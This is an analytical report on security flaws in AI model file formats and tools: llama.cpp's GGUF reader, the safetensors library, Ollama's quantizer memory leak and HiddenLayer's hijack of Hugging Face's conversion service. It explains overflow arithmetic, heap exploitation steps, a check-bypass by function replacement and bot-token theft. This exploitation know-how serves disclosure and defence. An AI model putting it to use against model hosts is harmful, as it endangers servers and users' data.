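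Talos' *llama.cpp GGUF library info->ne heap-based buffer overflow vulnerability* (2024) describes a simpler mistake that involves no arithmetic overflow. Each tensor record had room for four dimensions, but the reader wrote as many as the file specified, and the file's 4-byte count can be as high as about 4.3 billion.

Both teams confirmed that the program wrote outside its memory blocks. Archibald's test file made the reader write 1,280 records of 48 bytes each, about 61,000 bytes, starting in a block of 224 bytes. The program aborted when the memory allocator detected the damage. Talos ran the reader under AddressSanitizer, a testing tool that stops a program at its first invalid memory access, so its tests ended at the first write outside the block.

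Talos scored its flaws 8.8 out of 10 and said they could lead to code execution. Archibald called the heap overflows "fairly easy to exploit", because an attacker could control the overwriting data and use other parts of the file to arrange the heap beforehand. This is a good argument, but neither team published a file that ran code.

### The flaws of 2025 and an incomplete fix

The commit list in llama.cpp's *GGUF split Example* shows a January 2025 rewrite of the GGUF code in C++. The next flaws became known that summer, though the rewrite did not necessarily introduce them.

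OSV's *CVE-2025-49847* (2025) describes a buffer overflow outside the shared reader, in the code that loads a model's vocabulary. The developers fixed it in build b5662. The shared reader can load every string in the vocabulary correctly and still pass one to code whose buffer is too small for it.

The other, CVE-2025-53630, was in the reader itself. When a program requests the weights, the reader adds up the tensor sizes so it can reserve one block of memory for all of them. It did not check whether the running total wrapped around.

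The advisory on GitHub includes a test with two tensors whose sizes add up to 2^64 + 1,024 bytes. The reader calculated the total as 1,024 bytes and reserved a block of memory on that basis. It then added the second tensor's offset to the start of the block, which gave an address far outside the block. A small program that prints the first few numbers of each tensor crashed when it tried to read that address.

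The advisory warns that other files could make a program leak memory, or write outside the block during quantization. NVD's *CVE-2025-53630 Detail* (2025) lists the fix and a severity score of 8.9. In the later copy on Hugging Face, the GGUF reader checks before each addition that the new total will fit.

The fix protected the total size of the weights but not the next calculation, which adds the memory the reader needs for its own tensor records to that total. Vulners' *llama.cpp has a Heap Buffer Overflow via Integer Overflow in mem_size Calculation* identifies this addition as the source of CVE-2026-27940.

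For example, suppose the weights appear to need 2^64 − 32 bytes and the records need 1,000. The first number is small enough to pass the 2025 check, but when the reader adds the second, the sum wraps around to 968. The reader would reserve 968 bytes and then try to load nearly 2^64 bytes of weights. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail* (2026), the flaw let an attacker write at least 528 bytes of chosen data past the end of the buffer. The developers fixed it in build b8146.

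The faulty sum affected only programs that requested the weights from the shared reader. The split tool was therefore not exposed, but the quantizer probably was if the user supplied a malicious importance matrix.

The April 2026 copy also checks the second sum, and it rejects any attempt to load more data than the file has left. This size check would have stopped the attack even with the arithmetic error in place, because no real file is close to 2^64 bytes long.

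### The tensor that appeared to need 4 MB

CVE-2026-33298 was in the function that calculates the size of a single tensor. The function starts with the size of one element. It then adds (length − 1) × stride for each dimension, where the stride is the distance in bytes between neighbouring elements along that dimension.

GitHub's *Heap Buffer Overflow via Integer Overflow in GGUF Tensor Parsing* (2026) works through a tensor of 1,024 by 1,024 by 2^42 + 1 four-byte numbers. The strides are 4, 4,096 and 2^22 bytes, so the size is:

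4 + (1,023 × 4) + (1,023 × 4,096) + (2^42 × 2^22)

The last term is exactly 2^64, which wraps around to zero. The other terms add up to 4,194,304 bytes, or about 4 MB. The real tensor would need about 18 billion gigabytes.

The reader already checked the dimensions, but it counted elements instead of bytes. This tensor has about 2^62 elements, which is below the limit of roughly 2^63, but at four bytes each they take up more than 2^64 bytes. The later copy on Hugging Face catches the error by dividing the largest allowed size by the element size and comparing the result with the number of elements.

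A miscalculated size does little damage if every step uses it. In Debian's source, the split tool uses the same size to reserve its buffer and to copy the data. An affected version would therefore probably have copied 4 MB without an overflow, then written the false dimensions into the new file. The danger arises when a later step tries to process the whole tensor using those dimensions.

The advisory mentions a crash and describes code execution only as a potential result. It lists versions before b7437 as affected but b7824 as the patched version, so the status of the builds in between is unclear. GCVE's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) lists every build before b7824 as affected, which is the safer reading. Users who updated to b7824 were still exposed to CVE-2026-27940, which the developers fixed more than 300 builds later.

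### The automated audit of May 2026

On 15 May 2026, someone posted six more reports to oss-security, a public mailing list for security problems in open-source software. Openwall's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in llama.cpp GGUF Format Parsers* (2026) credits Hermes Agent, an AI agent from Nous Research, with finding the flaws in an automated audit that day. The post rates one flaw critical, two high and three medium. Several of these ratings look too high when compared with the source code.

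The supposedly critical flaw concerns alignment. llama.cpp requires the alignment to be a power of two but sets no upper limit. According to the post, an alignment of 2^31 causes incorrect rounding even on 64-bit computers and lets an attacker move the reader to a position of their choice.

The limit is indeed missing, but the arithmetic in the post treats the alignment as a 32-bit number. The copy on Hugging Face stores it in a variable that is 64 bits wide on a 64-bit computer, where the rounding works correctly and gives a position about 2 GB into the file. If the file is shorter than that, loading weights from there should simply fail. The concern is more plausible on 32-bit computers.

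The test file in the post does not support the claim either. It gives the wrong length for the name of the alignment field and labels the value as a floating-point number, so the reader would probably reject the file before using the alignment.

The score of 9.1 is also hard to justify. It assumes that the attack needs no user action, whereas the GCVE record for CVE-2026-33298 assumes that someone has to open the file. That flaw scored only 7.8, even though it involves a heap overflow.

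One of the flaws rated high is that llama.cpp allows strings of up to 1 GB and arrays of about a billion elements. By the post's calculation, an array of such strings could in theory require an exabyte of memory. But llama.cpp checks each string's length against the number of bytes left in the file, so the attacker would have to supply a file of roughly that size. Lower limits would still be sensible for a service with little memory.

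The other flaw rated high is in the Python reader and is the most relevant to people who write conversion scripts. Unlike the C++ reader, the Python reader does not limit the number of dimensions. A false count could make it request about 34 GB of dimension values, which would probably exhaust the computer's memory, according to the post. The effect may be milder because the reader maps the file into memory instead of copying it all, and NumPy, the Python library it uses, normally stops at the end of the available data. A limit of four dimensions would fix the problem and take only a couple of lines of code.

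Existing checks seem to cover two of the three flaws rated medium. The post warns about unknown type codes and about division by zero when a number type has a block size of zero, but the April copy already rejects unknown types, arrays inside arrays and zero block sizes before it reaches the division. The third report describes a mostly theoretical risk in conversions between signed and unsigned numbers.

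The llama.cpp maintainers do not appear to have replied publicly to the post. Tech Times' *llama.cpp GGUF Parser Flaws* reported that none of the six flaws had a CVE number, so security scanners that rely on those numbers would not detect them.

Two later entries add little so far. vuln.today's *ZDI-CAN-30979* (2026) lists a llama.cpp flaw that a researcher reported on 22 May, with a disclosure deadline of 19 September. The flaw's score of 5.5 is based only on a crash or loss of service, and the listing does not identify the affected component.

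OSV's *CVE-2026-52131* (September 2026) describes a failed assertion in the GGUF reader of build b5693 and earlier. An assertion is a check that stops the program when something is wrong, so the record's score of 7.5 for loss of confidential data, with no effect on availability, is probably a mistake. The affected builds are also older than the fixes for all the 2026 flaws in the shared reader.

### Why the fixes were incomplete

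Each fix addressed the reported calculation, but a GGUF reader uses the same numbers in several places. It multiplies dimensions to get a tensor's size, rounds that size up, adds it to a total and then adds space for its own records. A number that doesn't cause an overflow at one step can still cause one at the next.

The steps are also spread across the code. The faulty size function in CVE-2026-33298 was in llama.cpp's general tensor code, in a different file from the GGUF reader, so a developer who reviewed only the reader could easily have assumed that the function returned a correct size.

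The GitHub advisory for that flaw recommends checked arithmetic, in which operations signal an overflow instead of silently wrapping. This would be more reliable than adding one comparison after each new bug report, as long as the developers used it throughout the code.

Fixes also take time to reach other software. In March 2026, Alexander B (2026) opened a ticket about CVE-2026-33298 for the llama-cpp-python package in Fedora, a Linux distribution. The ticket was still marked as new in June. The hosted quantizer GGUF-my-repo takes the latest llama.cpp code every six hours, according to Debian's *README.md*, so it gets fixes quickly but also any new flaws.

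*Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) describes the ten llama.cpp flaws presented at DEF CON 34. The security company Cyera began reporting them in July 2025 but had trouble getting a response. The maintainers closed several of the advisories without a fix, and Cyera eventually obtained CVE numbers through another company, VulnCheck.

Five of the ten flaws were still unpatched on 1 June 2026, so Cyera published its own patches. At least four of those five were in parts of llama.cpp other than the GGUF reader, such as its web server. They are evidence of a difficult reporting process but not of unpatched flaws in the reader.

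### From a crash to code execution

An out-of-bounds write often just crashes the program. To run their own code, an attacker has to overwrite something useful and keep the program running until it uses the new value. A common target is the address of a function that the program will call later.

The attacker must first place a suitable target in memory just after the overflowing block. The target's position depends on what the program has already stored on the heap, and may change with the operating system, the build of llama.cpp or the rest of the model file.

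The attacker also needs to know the address of the code they want the program to run. Modern operating systems use address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which places code and data at different addresses each time a program starts. A second flaw that leaks an address can defeat this. Sometimes an attacker can instead change only the last few bits of an existing address, which ASLR does not randomise. Operating systems also usually block programs from running data as code, so the attacker has to chain together pieces of code already in the program.

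Tokarev and Itach's tests on llama.cpp's web server show how far a memory error can be from code execution. In a flaw unrelated to GGUF, the server kept using a block of memory after releasing it. The researchers filled that block with their own data about once in 100 attempts, and the server then used one of their values as an address. They stopped there, noting that code execution would still require a way around ASLR and a convincing fake object in memory. For a similar flaw in an Android sample app, they describe a complete route to code execution.

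The contents of a malicious GGUF file are fixed before the program starts, so the file cannot adapt to the memory addresses in use, and a private user may open it only once. A hosted converter lets an attacker try repeatedly. If it also returns the converted file, a flaw that copies stray memory into the output could reveal an address to use in the next attempt.

The published accounts of the GGUF flaws do not describe anyone completing this process. The write in CVE-2026-27940 is probably among the most useful to an attacker because the attacker controls the contents of at least 528 bytes. The GCVE record for CVE-2026-33298 lists a proof of concept but no known attacks. In October 2026, it listed an estimated chance of about 0.5% that the flaw would be exploited within 30 days. These records are weak evidence that the flaws are hard to exploit, since a crash is usually enough to get a flaw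 fixed, so researchers often have no reason to go further.

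## Flaws in code written in memory-safe languages

Rust and Go normally stop a program from writing past the end of a block of memory, the error that caused most of the flaws in llama.cpp's GGUF reader. Hugging Face wrote the core of its safetensors library in Rust. Much of Ollama, a program that runs language models and serves them to other programs over a network, is written in Go.

Safetensors and Ollama have both had errors similar to those in llama.cpp, in which the program used a false size from the file without checking it. In safetensors, these errors at worst caused a crash or let two programs read the same file differently. In Ollama, an attacker could make the server copy other users' conversations into a model file and send that file elsewhere. This was possible because the developers had bypassed Go's memory-safety protection where the error occurred.

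### What the languages check

In Rust and Go, a program usually accesses a block of memory through a slice, which records the block's start and length. When the program accesses an item in the slice, the language checks the item's position against the recorded length. If the position is too high, the program panics, stopping with an error instead of touching neighbouring memory. Both languages also manage the release of memory, which normally prevents a program from using a block after releasing it, as llama.cpp's web server did.

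On a server, a panic can end the process for every user, unless the programmers have arranged to catch it.

Memory-safe languages do much less to check whether the numbers in a file make sense. In Go, a product too large for its integer variable wraps round without warning. Rust detects this by default in debug builds, which programmers use for testing, but not in the faster release builds that users install. A program in either language will also request as much memory as a length in the file specifies, unless the programmer sets a limit.

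Programmers can also switch the memory checks off, using blocks marked `unsafe` in Rust or the `unsafe` package in Go. They do this for speed or to exchange data with C libraries, but a false length in such code is as dangerous as it would be in C.

### The audit of safetensors

EleutherAI hired Trail of Bits to review the safetensors library, and two consultants did the review from 20 to 24 March 2023. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, list ten findings. They rated three as medium severity, three as low and three as informational. They could not determine the severity of the tenth, an unrestricted pickle load in the conversion utility.

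The auditors also rated the code's memory safety "strong", but its arithmetic, data handling and documentation "weak". In a C library, weak arithmetic and data handling would be a serious warning of memory corruption.

Their most emphasised finding was that the library never compared the tensor positions in the header with the actual length of the file. It did check that each tensor started where the previous one ended and that its length matched its shape.

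In the toy checkpoint, `attention` occupies bytes 0 to 24 of the data and `embedding` bytes 24 to 40. If the file were cut off after byte 24 of the data, the library would still have accepted the header and returned `attention` correctly. When the program tried to load `embedding`, the library would have tried to take bytes 24 to 40 from a 24-byte slice, and the Rust code would have panicked. A C program with the same mistake might have returned 16 bytes of adjacent memory.

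The second medium finding was an overflow in the size calculation. The library multiplied the dimensions together, multiplied the result by the bytes per number, and compared the product with the positions in the header. If the header gave `embedding` a single dimension of 2^62 + 4, the calculation at four bytes per number would be:

4 × (2^62 + 4) = 2^64 + 16

This wraps round to 16, the distance from byte 24 to byte 40, so the false shape would have passed the check. The error would have surfaced only when a program requested part of the tensor. The library would then have used the false shape to calculate a position far beyond the 16 bytes, and Rust would have panicked again.

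Rust could stop both errors because the library contained no unsafe code. Its Python bindings contained a small amount, to map files into memory. Rust's protection ends when the data pass to code in another language. If a converter passed the false shape and the 16 bytes to a C function that relied on the shape, the function could read far past the end of those bytes.

A program may not panic when it requests the wrong part of a tensor, either. The library did not compare the requested range with the tensor's shape, so a request for the first four numbers of a three-number row could return those three and the first number of the next row. Rust's bounds check passes because that position is still inside the slice. The caller gets a wrong answer, but not another program's data.

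### One file, two models

The library ignored any data beyond the length declared in the header, so an attacker could append a second file in another format and create a polyglot, a file valid in two formats.

This works well with ZIP archives, because ZIP tools accept files with other data in front of the archive. Keras's newer model format is a ZIP archive, so one file could hold a harmless safetensors model and a backdoored Keras model. A company might inspect the first and then load the second with a different program. Dahlgren and colleagues made their own report a demonstration: the PDF is also a ZIP archive, which contains example safetensors files that double as Keras, PDF, ZIP and TFRecords files. (TFRecords is a data format from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework.)

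An attacker can also make a polyglot by controlling the first bytes of the file. Many formats begin with a signature, a few fixed bytes that programs use to recognise them. A Safetensors file instead begins with the length of its header, so an attacker can choose a length whose bytes match another format's signature and pad the header to that length. The library's limit on header size blocks signatures that would require a longer header.

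Two programs can also disagree about a file that both of them treat as safetensors. The JSON standard does not specify what a program should do if a name appears twice in the header. Suppose a header lists `embedding` at bytes 24 to 40 and then again at bytes 40 to 56:

| Reader | What it does with the second `embedding` |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face's library | Rejects the file |
| Python's built-in JSON parser | Keeps the last entry, bytes 40 to 56 |
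| `buger/jsonparser`, a popular parser for Go | Keeps the first entry, bytes 24 to 40 |

A scanner in Python could approve one set of weights while a Go program loaded another. The auditors rated this as low severity, which seems right for people who use Hugging Face's own library. It matters more for converters, because a short script may well read the header with Python's JSON parser instead of the official library. One independent safetensors reader in Python already used that parser at the time of the audit.

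According to *Ollama GGUF Parser*, an unconfirmed report on Hugging Face, Ollama's GGUF reader accepts two tensors with the same name, and tensors whose data overlap. llama.cpp rejects duplicate names. If the report is correct, a file that llama.cpp rejects could load in Ollama with different weights from those a reviewer examined.

Memory safety does not prevent these disagreements, because each program can stay within its own memory and still follow its own rules. Only a precise specification can make the rules the same. The auditors therefore recommended adding a signature and a version number and, in the long term, replacing the JSON header with a binary one. Safetensors files still begin with a length and a JSON header, so Hugging Face has not adopted the larger changes.

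### What Hugging Face fixed

Dahlgren and colleagues reviewed the repairs on 26 April 2023 and counted nine of the ten findings as resolved. The library now rejects files with data left over at the end, checks the size calculation for overflow, and checks requested ranges against the tensor's shape. Hugging Face also added tests with malformed files, which the library had mostly lacked. Its existing tests ran more than 87% of the lines, but few exercised the error-handling code.

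The unresolved finding was informational. The auditors had suggested refusing tensors with no elements. Hugging Face made the change but had to reverse it because PyTorch and other libraries produce models that contain such tensors.

Some issues listed as "resolved" involved no code change. Hugging Face dealt with the duplicate names by improving the documentation, which cannot ensure that other people's parsers follow it. It also documented that tensors may contain infinite or undefined values, and added a warning and a confirmation step to the conversion utility.

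The fix for polyglots is probably also incomplete. A safetensors tensor may contain any bytes, so an attacker could presumably declare the appended file as another tensor and pass a check on the file's length.

The audit was a week's work by two people, who warn against treating their list of findings as complete. The lack of unsafe code is more reassuring than the lack of severe findings, because Rust's checks also apply to mistakes the auditors missed. EleutherAI's headline that safetensors is "safe and ready to become the default" was therefore fair as a comparison with pickle, but it does not apply to other programs that read the format or to the code that receives the tensors.

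### How Ollama copied its own memory into a model

Ollama can quantize a model that a user uploads. In February 2026, Cyera reported that an attacker could use this feature to steal data from the server's memory. *Bleeding Llama* (Cyera, 2026) explains the flaw, now tracked as CVE-2026-7482, and how an attack works.

The attacker uploads a GGUF file containing a tensor in F16, a format that stores each number in 2 bytes. The header declares 1,000,000 numbers, but the file contains only, say, 1,000. The attacker then asks Ollama to convert the model to F32, which uses 4 bytes per number.

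Ollama loads the 2,000 bytes of real data. It multiplies the dimensions in the header to find out how many numbers to convert, and gets 1,000,000. It does not check this count against the amount of data it has loaded.

Go would normally catch the mistake, because a slice of the real data would be 2,000 bytes long. But the quantizer called `unsafe.Slice`, a function from Go's unsafe package that makes a slice from a starting address and any length the programmer gives it. CERT/CC's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) identifies this call as the source of the unsafe access. The length came from the attacker's header, so any later bounds check would have used a false limit. A C routine then did the conversion, and C does not check bounds.

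The routine reads 2 bytes for each declared number:

1,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2,000,000 bytes read

2,000,000 − 2,000 = 1,998,000 bytes from outside the tensor

The converter therefore processes about 2 MB of the server's memory as if it were weights. The new tensor is 4 MB, and only its first 4,000 bytes come from numbers the attacker supplied.

The choice of formats matters because most quantization rounds numbers, which would garble the stolen data, but every F16 number has an exact equivalent in F32. For example, the two bytes of the text "Hi" represent 2,704 when read as an F16 number. Ollama writes 2,704 as a 4-byte F32 number, which the attacker can convert back to the same two bytes. A 4-bit format would have rounded 2,704 and nearby numbers to the same value.

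Ollama always converts to F32 first and then to the requested format. Since the attacker asked for F32, the second conversion changes nothing. Ollama saves the result as an ordinary model.

The attacker still had to retrieve the model. Ollama has a command that uploads a model to a registry, a server that stores models for others to download. The command takes the registry's address from the model's name, so the attacker could put their own server's address there. The attack took three requests, to upload the file, create the model and send it to the attacker's server, and none of them required a password.

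In Cyera's test, three users were chatting with a Llama 3.1 model on the same server. The stolen memory contained their messages, the system prompts (standing instructions) of other models, and environment variables, which often hold passwords for other services. Cyera also claims that an attacker could extract the server's entire heap, but one request returns only the memory after the tensor's data. A much larger count would probably reach an address with no memory behind it and crash the server. An attacker could repeat the request to collect different pieces, but would have little control over which ones.

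This attack was much easier than exploiting one of llama.cpp's memory errors to run code. The attacker only had to read memory, and the converter put the data in a form the attacker could retrieve.

Ollama's developers fixed the flaw in version 0.17.1. The program now checks that each tensor's data fit inside the file, and the quantizer checks the length again before the unsafe read. In the example, the program would reject the file at the first check because the header declares 2,000,000 bytes of data and the file has only 2,000.

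### Conflicting accounts of the Ollama flaw

The official record, CVE Program's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), gives Ollama's default address as 127.0.0.1, which only programs on the same computer can reach. According to the record, many operators change this to 0.0.0.0, which opens the server to other computers. Its first suggested workaround is to keep the default. Cyera reports that Ollama accepts connections from other computers by default, but the record is more reliable on this point.

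Cyera's estimate that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the public internet could still be right, since operators may have exposed them deliberately. But the estimate includes servers running any version, so the number that were vulnerable is unknown.

The accounts also disagree about when the fix came out. trackr.live's *Bleeding Llama* dates version 0.17.1 to 1 May 2026. The CVE Program record gives 25 February as the date on which the flaw became public, and Cyera's timeline has Ollama sharing the proposed fix that day. A download list, HagiCode's *ollama*, dates the later version 0.17.4 to 27 February, so 0.17.1 must have come out by then. The May date probably comes from Cyera's timeline, which gives it as the day the CVE was published. (The official record says 4 May, and the timeline also includes 29 February 2026, a day that did not exist.)

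In the meantime, users had little reason to update quickly. *Update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.24.0*, a software-update request, reproduces Ollama's release notes. The entry for 0.17.1 mentions support for a new model family, lower memory use and a setting for automatic downloads, but no security fix. Cyera had warned Ollama about the omission on 26 February. For more than two months, anyone who studied the code change could have worked out the flaw, while most users did not know they needed the update.

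The two severity scores do not conflict, because the 9.1 was calculated under version 3.1 of the CVSS scoring system and the 8.8 under version 4.0. The official record contains both, and NVD's *CVE-2026-7482* shows the second. Both scores are based on an attacker being able to reach the server over a network without logging in. That is accurate for a server that its operator has opened to the internet but exaggerates the danger of a default installation.

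OSV's *GO-2026-5748* (2026), an entry in the database that Go developers use to check their dependencies, mentions only a possible crash. A developer who read only this entry would seriously underestimate the flaw.

### A second report of the same flaw?

Jeremy Brown found CVE-2026-5757 with the help of AI. CERT/CC notified Ollama on 9 February 2026, a week after Cyera's first report. CERT/CC published its note on 22 April and said that it had been unable to reach Ollama and that no patch was available.

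Like Cyera's report, the note describes how the quantizer takes the number of elements from the header, makes an unsafe slice of that length, and writes the out-of-bounds memory into a new model that the attacker can send to another server. The note recommends checking the header against the actual size of the data before any memory operation. Version 0.17.1 had introduced such a check eight weeks earlier.

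The two reports therefore probably describe the same flaw, or two so similar that one fix covers both. CERT/CC seems to have missed the patch because Ollama did not reply and the release notes did not mention it. CVE Program's *CVE-2026-5757* (2026), published in June, is consistent with this because the only version it lists as affected, 0.13.5, is older than the fix. But it does not mention CVE-2026-7482 or name a fixed version, and neither Ollama nor CERT/CC appears to have confirmed the connection.

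CERT/CC also warns that an attacker could write to the server's memory, which would be more serious. But it explains only how the server reads too much, and the scores in both official records are calculated as if an attacker cannot alter data. The second flaw scores 7.5 rather than 9.1 only because its score excludes the risk of a crash.

In both records, CISA's assessment lists no known exploitation. For CVE-2026-7482, this is weak evidence that nobody had exploited the flaw, because CISA assessed it on 4 May, the day the record was published. An attack would also have looked much like normal use of the server, in which someone uploads a model, converts it and publishes the result.

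### Small files that demand huge amounts of memory

A GGUF file can also crash Ollama when no unsafe code is involved. *CVE-2026-65315*, published in July 2026 by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a reader that reserved memory according to string lengths, dimension counts and array counts in the file without checking them against the number of bytes left. A file of less than 1 KB could list a string's length as one terabyte, and the server would try to reserve that much memory.

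Go prevents a program from writing outside its allocated memory, but the program can still crash if it needs more memory than the computer has. Go web servers often catch panics so that only one request fails, but according to INCIBE, these out-of-memory failures bypassed that safeguard and took down the whole server. The flaw scored 8.7 under CVSS 4.0 and 7.5 under CVSS 3.1, which is the usual 3.1 score for crashes whose only effect is loss of service.

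Earlier reports described similar flaws in Ollama. OSV's *CVE-2025-0315* (2025) covers a GGUF file that made versions up to 0.3.14 allocate unlimited memory, and OSV's *CVE-2025-66960* (2026) describes an unchecked string length in version 0.12.10. As in llama.cpp, fixing one calculation did not fix the others.

Ollama's code makes this harder to avoid because it contains two GGUF readers written in Go. According to *Ollama GGUF Parser*, the newer reader limits string length, array size and the number of dimensions, but those limits don't protect requests that go through the older one. Since version 0.30 in June 2026, Ollama has also used llama.cpp for compatibility with GGUF models (Ollama, *Improved performance and model support with GGUF*, 2026). Its users may therefore also be exposed to flaws in llama.cpp's C++ code, even though Ollama is mostly written in Go.

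## The 2024 demonstration against Hugging Face's conversion service

In February 2024, researchers at HiddenLayer showed that a malicious model could run code on the computer hosting Hugging Face's public safetensors converter. Auditors had described this kind of flaw almost a year earlier.

### An audit finding without a severity rating

The unrestricted pickle load that Trail of Bits reported in 2023 was in `convert.py`, a script in the safetensors project. Dahlgren and colleagues wrote that an attacker might exploit it by uploading a malicious PyTorch model to Hugging Face. The model's code would then run on the site's computers during conversion. They left the severity undetermined because they did not know whether Hugging Face ran the script on its site or, if it did, what protections it had.

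Hugging Face's conversion service was already running at the time of the audit. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) dates its first recorded conversion to 7 November 2022, more than four months earlier. Hugging Face was among the organisations that received the audit report, so the auditors could probably have found this out by asking the company.

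The auditors recommended that Hugging Face add a warning in the short term and, in the long term, either turn on PyTorch's restricted loader or remove the script. Hugging Face added only the warning, with a confirmation prompt.

The prompt offers little protection to someone who runs the script on their own computer, because pressing Enter counts as a yes. It doesn't protect the hosted service at all, because it appears only when someone starts the script from the command line, and the web application calls the conversion function directly.

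EleutherAI announced that the audit had found no critical flaw leading to code execution. That was a fair statement about the library, but readers could easily think it also covered the script.

### A service that accepted any public model

The conversion service runs on Hugging Face Spaces, where any user can host a small web application in a sandboxed container. According to HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, in early 2024 users entered the name of a repository that contained a file called `pytorch_model.bin`, and the service opened its pull request from the official SFconvertbot account.

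The user did not have to own the repository. Anyone could also submit a model of their own, including a malicious one.

Users converting a private repository also had to enter their own access token, which Hugging Face's code used instead of the bot's.

### From a local copy to the live service

The researchers first ran a copy of the service on their own system. They took AlexNet, an older image-recognition model, and added a command that printed a short message. The message appeared when the converter loaded the model, but the conversion then failed because the original and converted files differed in size by more than 1%.

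HiddenLayer attributed the difference to the added code. This is probably not the whole explanation, because AlexNet's weights take up more than 200 MB and the command was one short line. The tool that inserted the command may also have repacked the file.

The researchers could get past the check because the converter loaded the model before comparing the sizes. A running Python program can change which function a name refers to. The model's code made the name `check_file_size` refer to an unrelated function that also accepts two pieces of text. When the converter reached the size check, it called the substitute, got no error and carried on.

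The script's later comparison of tensors has the same weakness, because the model's code runs first in the same process and can replace the comparison. To catch a malicious model, a check must run before the model is loaded or in a separate program that the model's code cannot change.

HiddenLayer then submitted a model to the live service, which converted it and opened a pull request. In a further test, the researchers received, at an address they controlled, a web request that the model's code had sent from Hugging Face's system. This is direct evidence that the code ran on the live service and could contact external servers.

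Press reports understated this result. Security Boulevard's *Security Vulnerabilities Popping Up on Hugging Face’s AI Platform* (2024) describes the test on the local copy but not the one on the live service. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Vulnerability* (2024) calls hijacking the service "hypothetically possible".

### The token beside the converter

The container limited the damage an attack could do to Hugging Face itself. HiddenLayer acknowledged that most of the risk was to the repositories on the site and their users. But the service kept SFconvertbot's access token, which it needed to open pull requests, inside the container.

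The token was in an environment variable, a named value that the operating system gives to a program when it starts. Any code running in that program can read it, including code from a model the program has loaded. The researchers learned the variable's name from the service's source code.

HiddenLayer's researchers did not take the token. They inferred that an attacker could have stolen it because the model's code ran in the program that held the token, and that code could send data to an outside server. The inference is strong, although Hugging Face might have noticed the theft and cancelled the token. Nothing in HiddenLayer's account suggests that the container would have prevented the theft.

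The design became riskier in March 2023, the month of the audit, when the service began opening pull requests from a dedicated bot account. According to Casey and colleagues, it had previously opened each one from the account of the person who requested the conversion. After the change, any model that the service loaded could be used to reach the same widely recognised account.

The bot's token was useful to an attacker because it made a proposed change to someone else's model appear to come from Hugging Face. An attacker could propose a change without the token, since ordinary users' accounts had been doing that before March 2023. But owners were used to seeing SFconvertbot offer a safer copy of their weights, so they might accept an altered copy from the bot without much thought.

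### Whether malicious code could outlast one conversion

HiddenLayer also wanted to know whether an attacker could tamper with other people's later conversions. This would be possible if the service kept running between requests, because if one model replaced a function in memory, the replacement would still be there when the next model arrived.

The researchers tested this on their own application instead of the real converter. They built it on Hugging Face Spaces with Gradio, the web toolkit that the conversion service used. One function ran whatever code a user entered, and another always returned a greeting. The researchers replaced the greeting function, and the application still returned the altered response after they refreshed the page.

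This shows that refreshing the page did not restart an application of this kind. It is good evidence that the conversion service would have behaved the same way, but HiddenLayer went too far in saying it had "proved" that an attacker could run code whenever someone converted a model. The real service might have restarted on a schedule or after an error, which would normally have removed a change that existed only in memory.

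The researchers intended to target `save_file`, the function that writes the converted weights to disk. An attacker who replaced it could have altered each new model as the service saved it. If the service also compared the tensors afterward, the attacker would have had to disable that check too, but could have done so in the same way as the size check. The bot itself would then have opened the pull requests, so the attacker would not have needed to steal its token.

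The threat to private repositories also depended on malicious code persisting in the service, because a user's own token reached the service only when that user requested a conversion. HiddenLayer warned in its press release, *Supply Chain Vulnerability Impacts Millions of Users on the Hugging Face Platform*, that anyone who had entered a token was "liable to have had their token stolen". The research supports the weaker claim that an attacker could probably have stolen such tokens.

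### How an altered model could reach users

SFconvertbot's pull requests could have some effect even before a model's owner accepted them. According to the standard text that Hugging Face attaches to them, the interactive demo on the model's page will use the new file "even if this is not merged".

The Transformers library could also load weights from an unmerged pull request. According to *Make using safetensors files automated*, the message attached to a change in the library's code, if a user asks for safetensors weights that a repository does not have, the library looks for an open pull request that contains them and loads them from there. If the library finds none, it asks the conversion service to create one.

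The library's code accepts an existing pull request for a public model only if SFconvertbot opened it, which a code comment explains is to prevent security breaches. The rule stops a stranger from offering malicious weights in a pull request with the same title, but it would not stop someone with the bot's token. HiddenLayer did not test this attack, which would have worked only for models without a safetensors version.

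Altered weights are hard to spot by eye because the file is a long series of numbers, but they should be easy to find with a program because this kind of conversion does not round the weights. An owner who still has a trustworthy original can load both files safely and check that the tensors match exactly, allowing for duplicates that the converter removes. Casey and colleagues found that 98.7% of the repositories in their sample kept the old PyTorch files after conversion, so the original would usually have been available for comparison.

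### What the counts mean

HiddenLayer reported that the bot had made 42,657 contributions, but it had changed far fewer models. Casey and colleagues collected 43,596 of its pull requests in 2024 and found that owners had accepted only 13.9%, or about 6,000. Another 83.5% were still open.

These results contradict HiddenLayer's statement that owners widely accepted the bot's changes without dispute. Most owners ignored the changes, though not necessarily out of caution, since many of the repositories may have been unmaintained. The researchers found only 27 requests with at least two comments from people. Commenters often wanted to check that the converted model still worked, and some reported corrupted files or poorer results.

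The bot mattered more in repositories that people still maintained. In a separate sample of 1,032 repositories, Casey and colleagues found 418 changes that added safetensors files, and 95.7% of them came from accepting the bot's requests. This sample probably exaggerates the bot's importance because the researchers chose repositories that had changed in 2024, and accepting a request from the bot that year counted as a change.

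HiddenLayer's figure of 905 Google and Microsoft models needs a similar correction, because it is the total number of models the two companies had on the site. Both had accepted the bot's changes to some of their repositories, but HiddenLayer does not say how many.

HiddenLayer examined 20 models more closely, the ten most downloaded from each company, and their download counts give a better indication of the possible reach. Those whose owners had accepted a request from the bot were downloaded 16,342,855 times in the previous month. One Google image-recognition model accounted for 3,836,972 of these downloads.

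The download figures show why an attacker would want to impersonate the bot, although they don't count individual people. One accepted request to a popular repository could reach far more computers than thousands of ignored requests to obscure ones.

HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in the Google model. It asked whether someone might already have compromised the service, a reasonable question given how long the flaw had been there, but presented no evidence that anyone had. It did not report systematically comparing the bot's files with the originals.

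### Hugging Face's response and the service today

HiddenLayer contacted Hugging Face before publication so that the company could shut down the service or add safeguards. Neither Security Boulevard nor The Hacker News quoted a reply from Hugging Face in its report.

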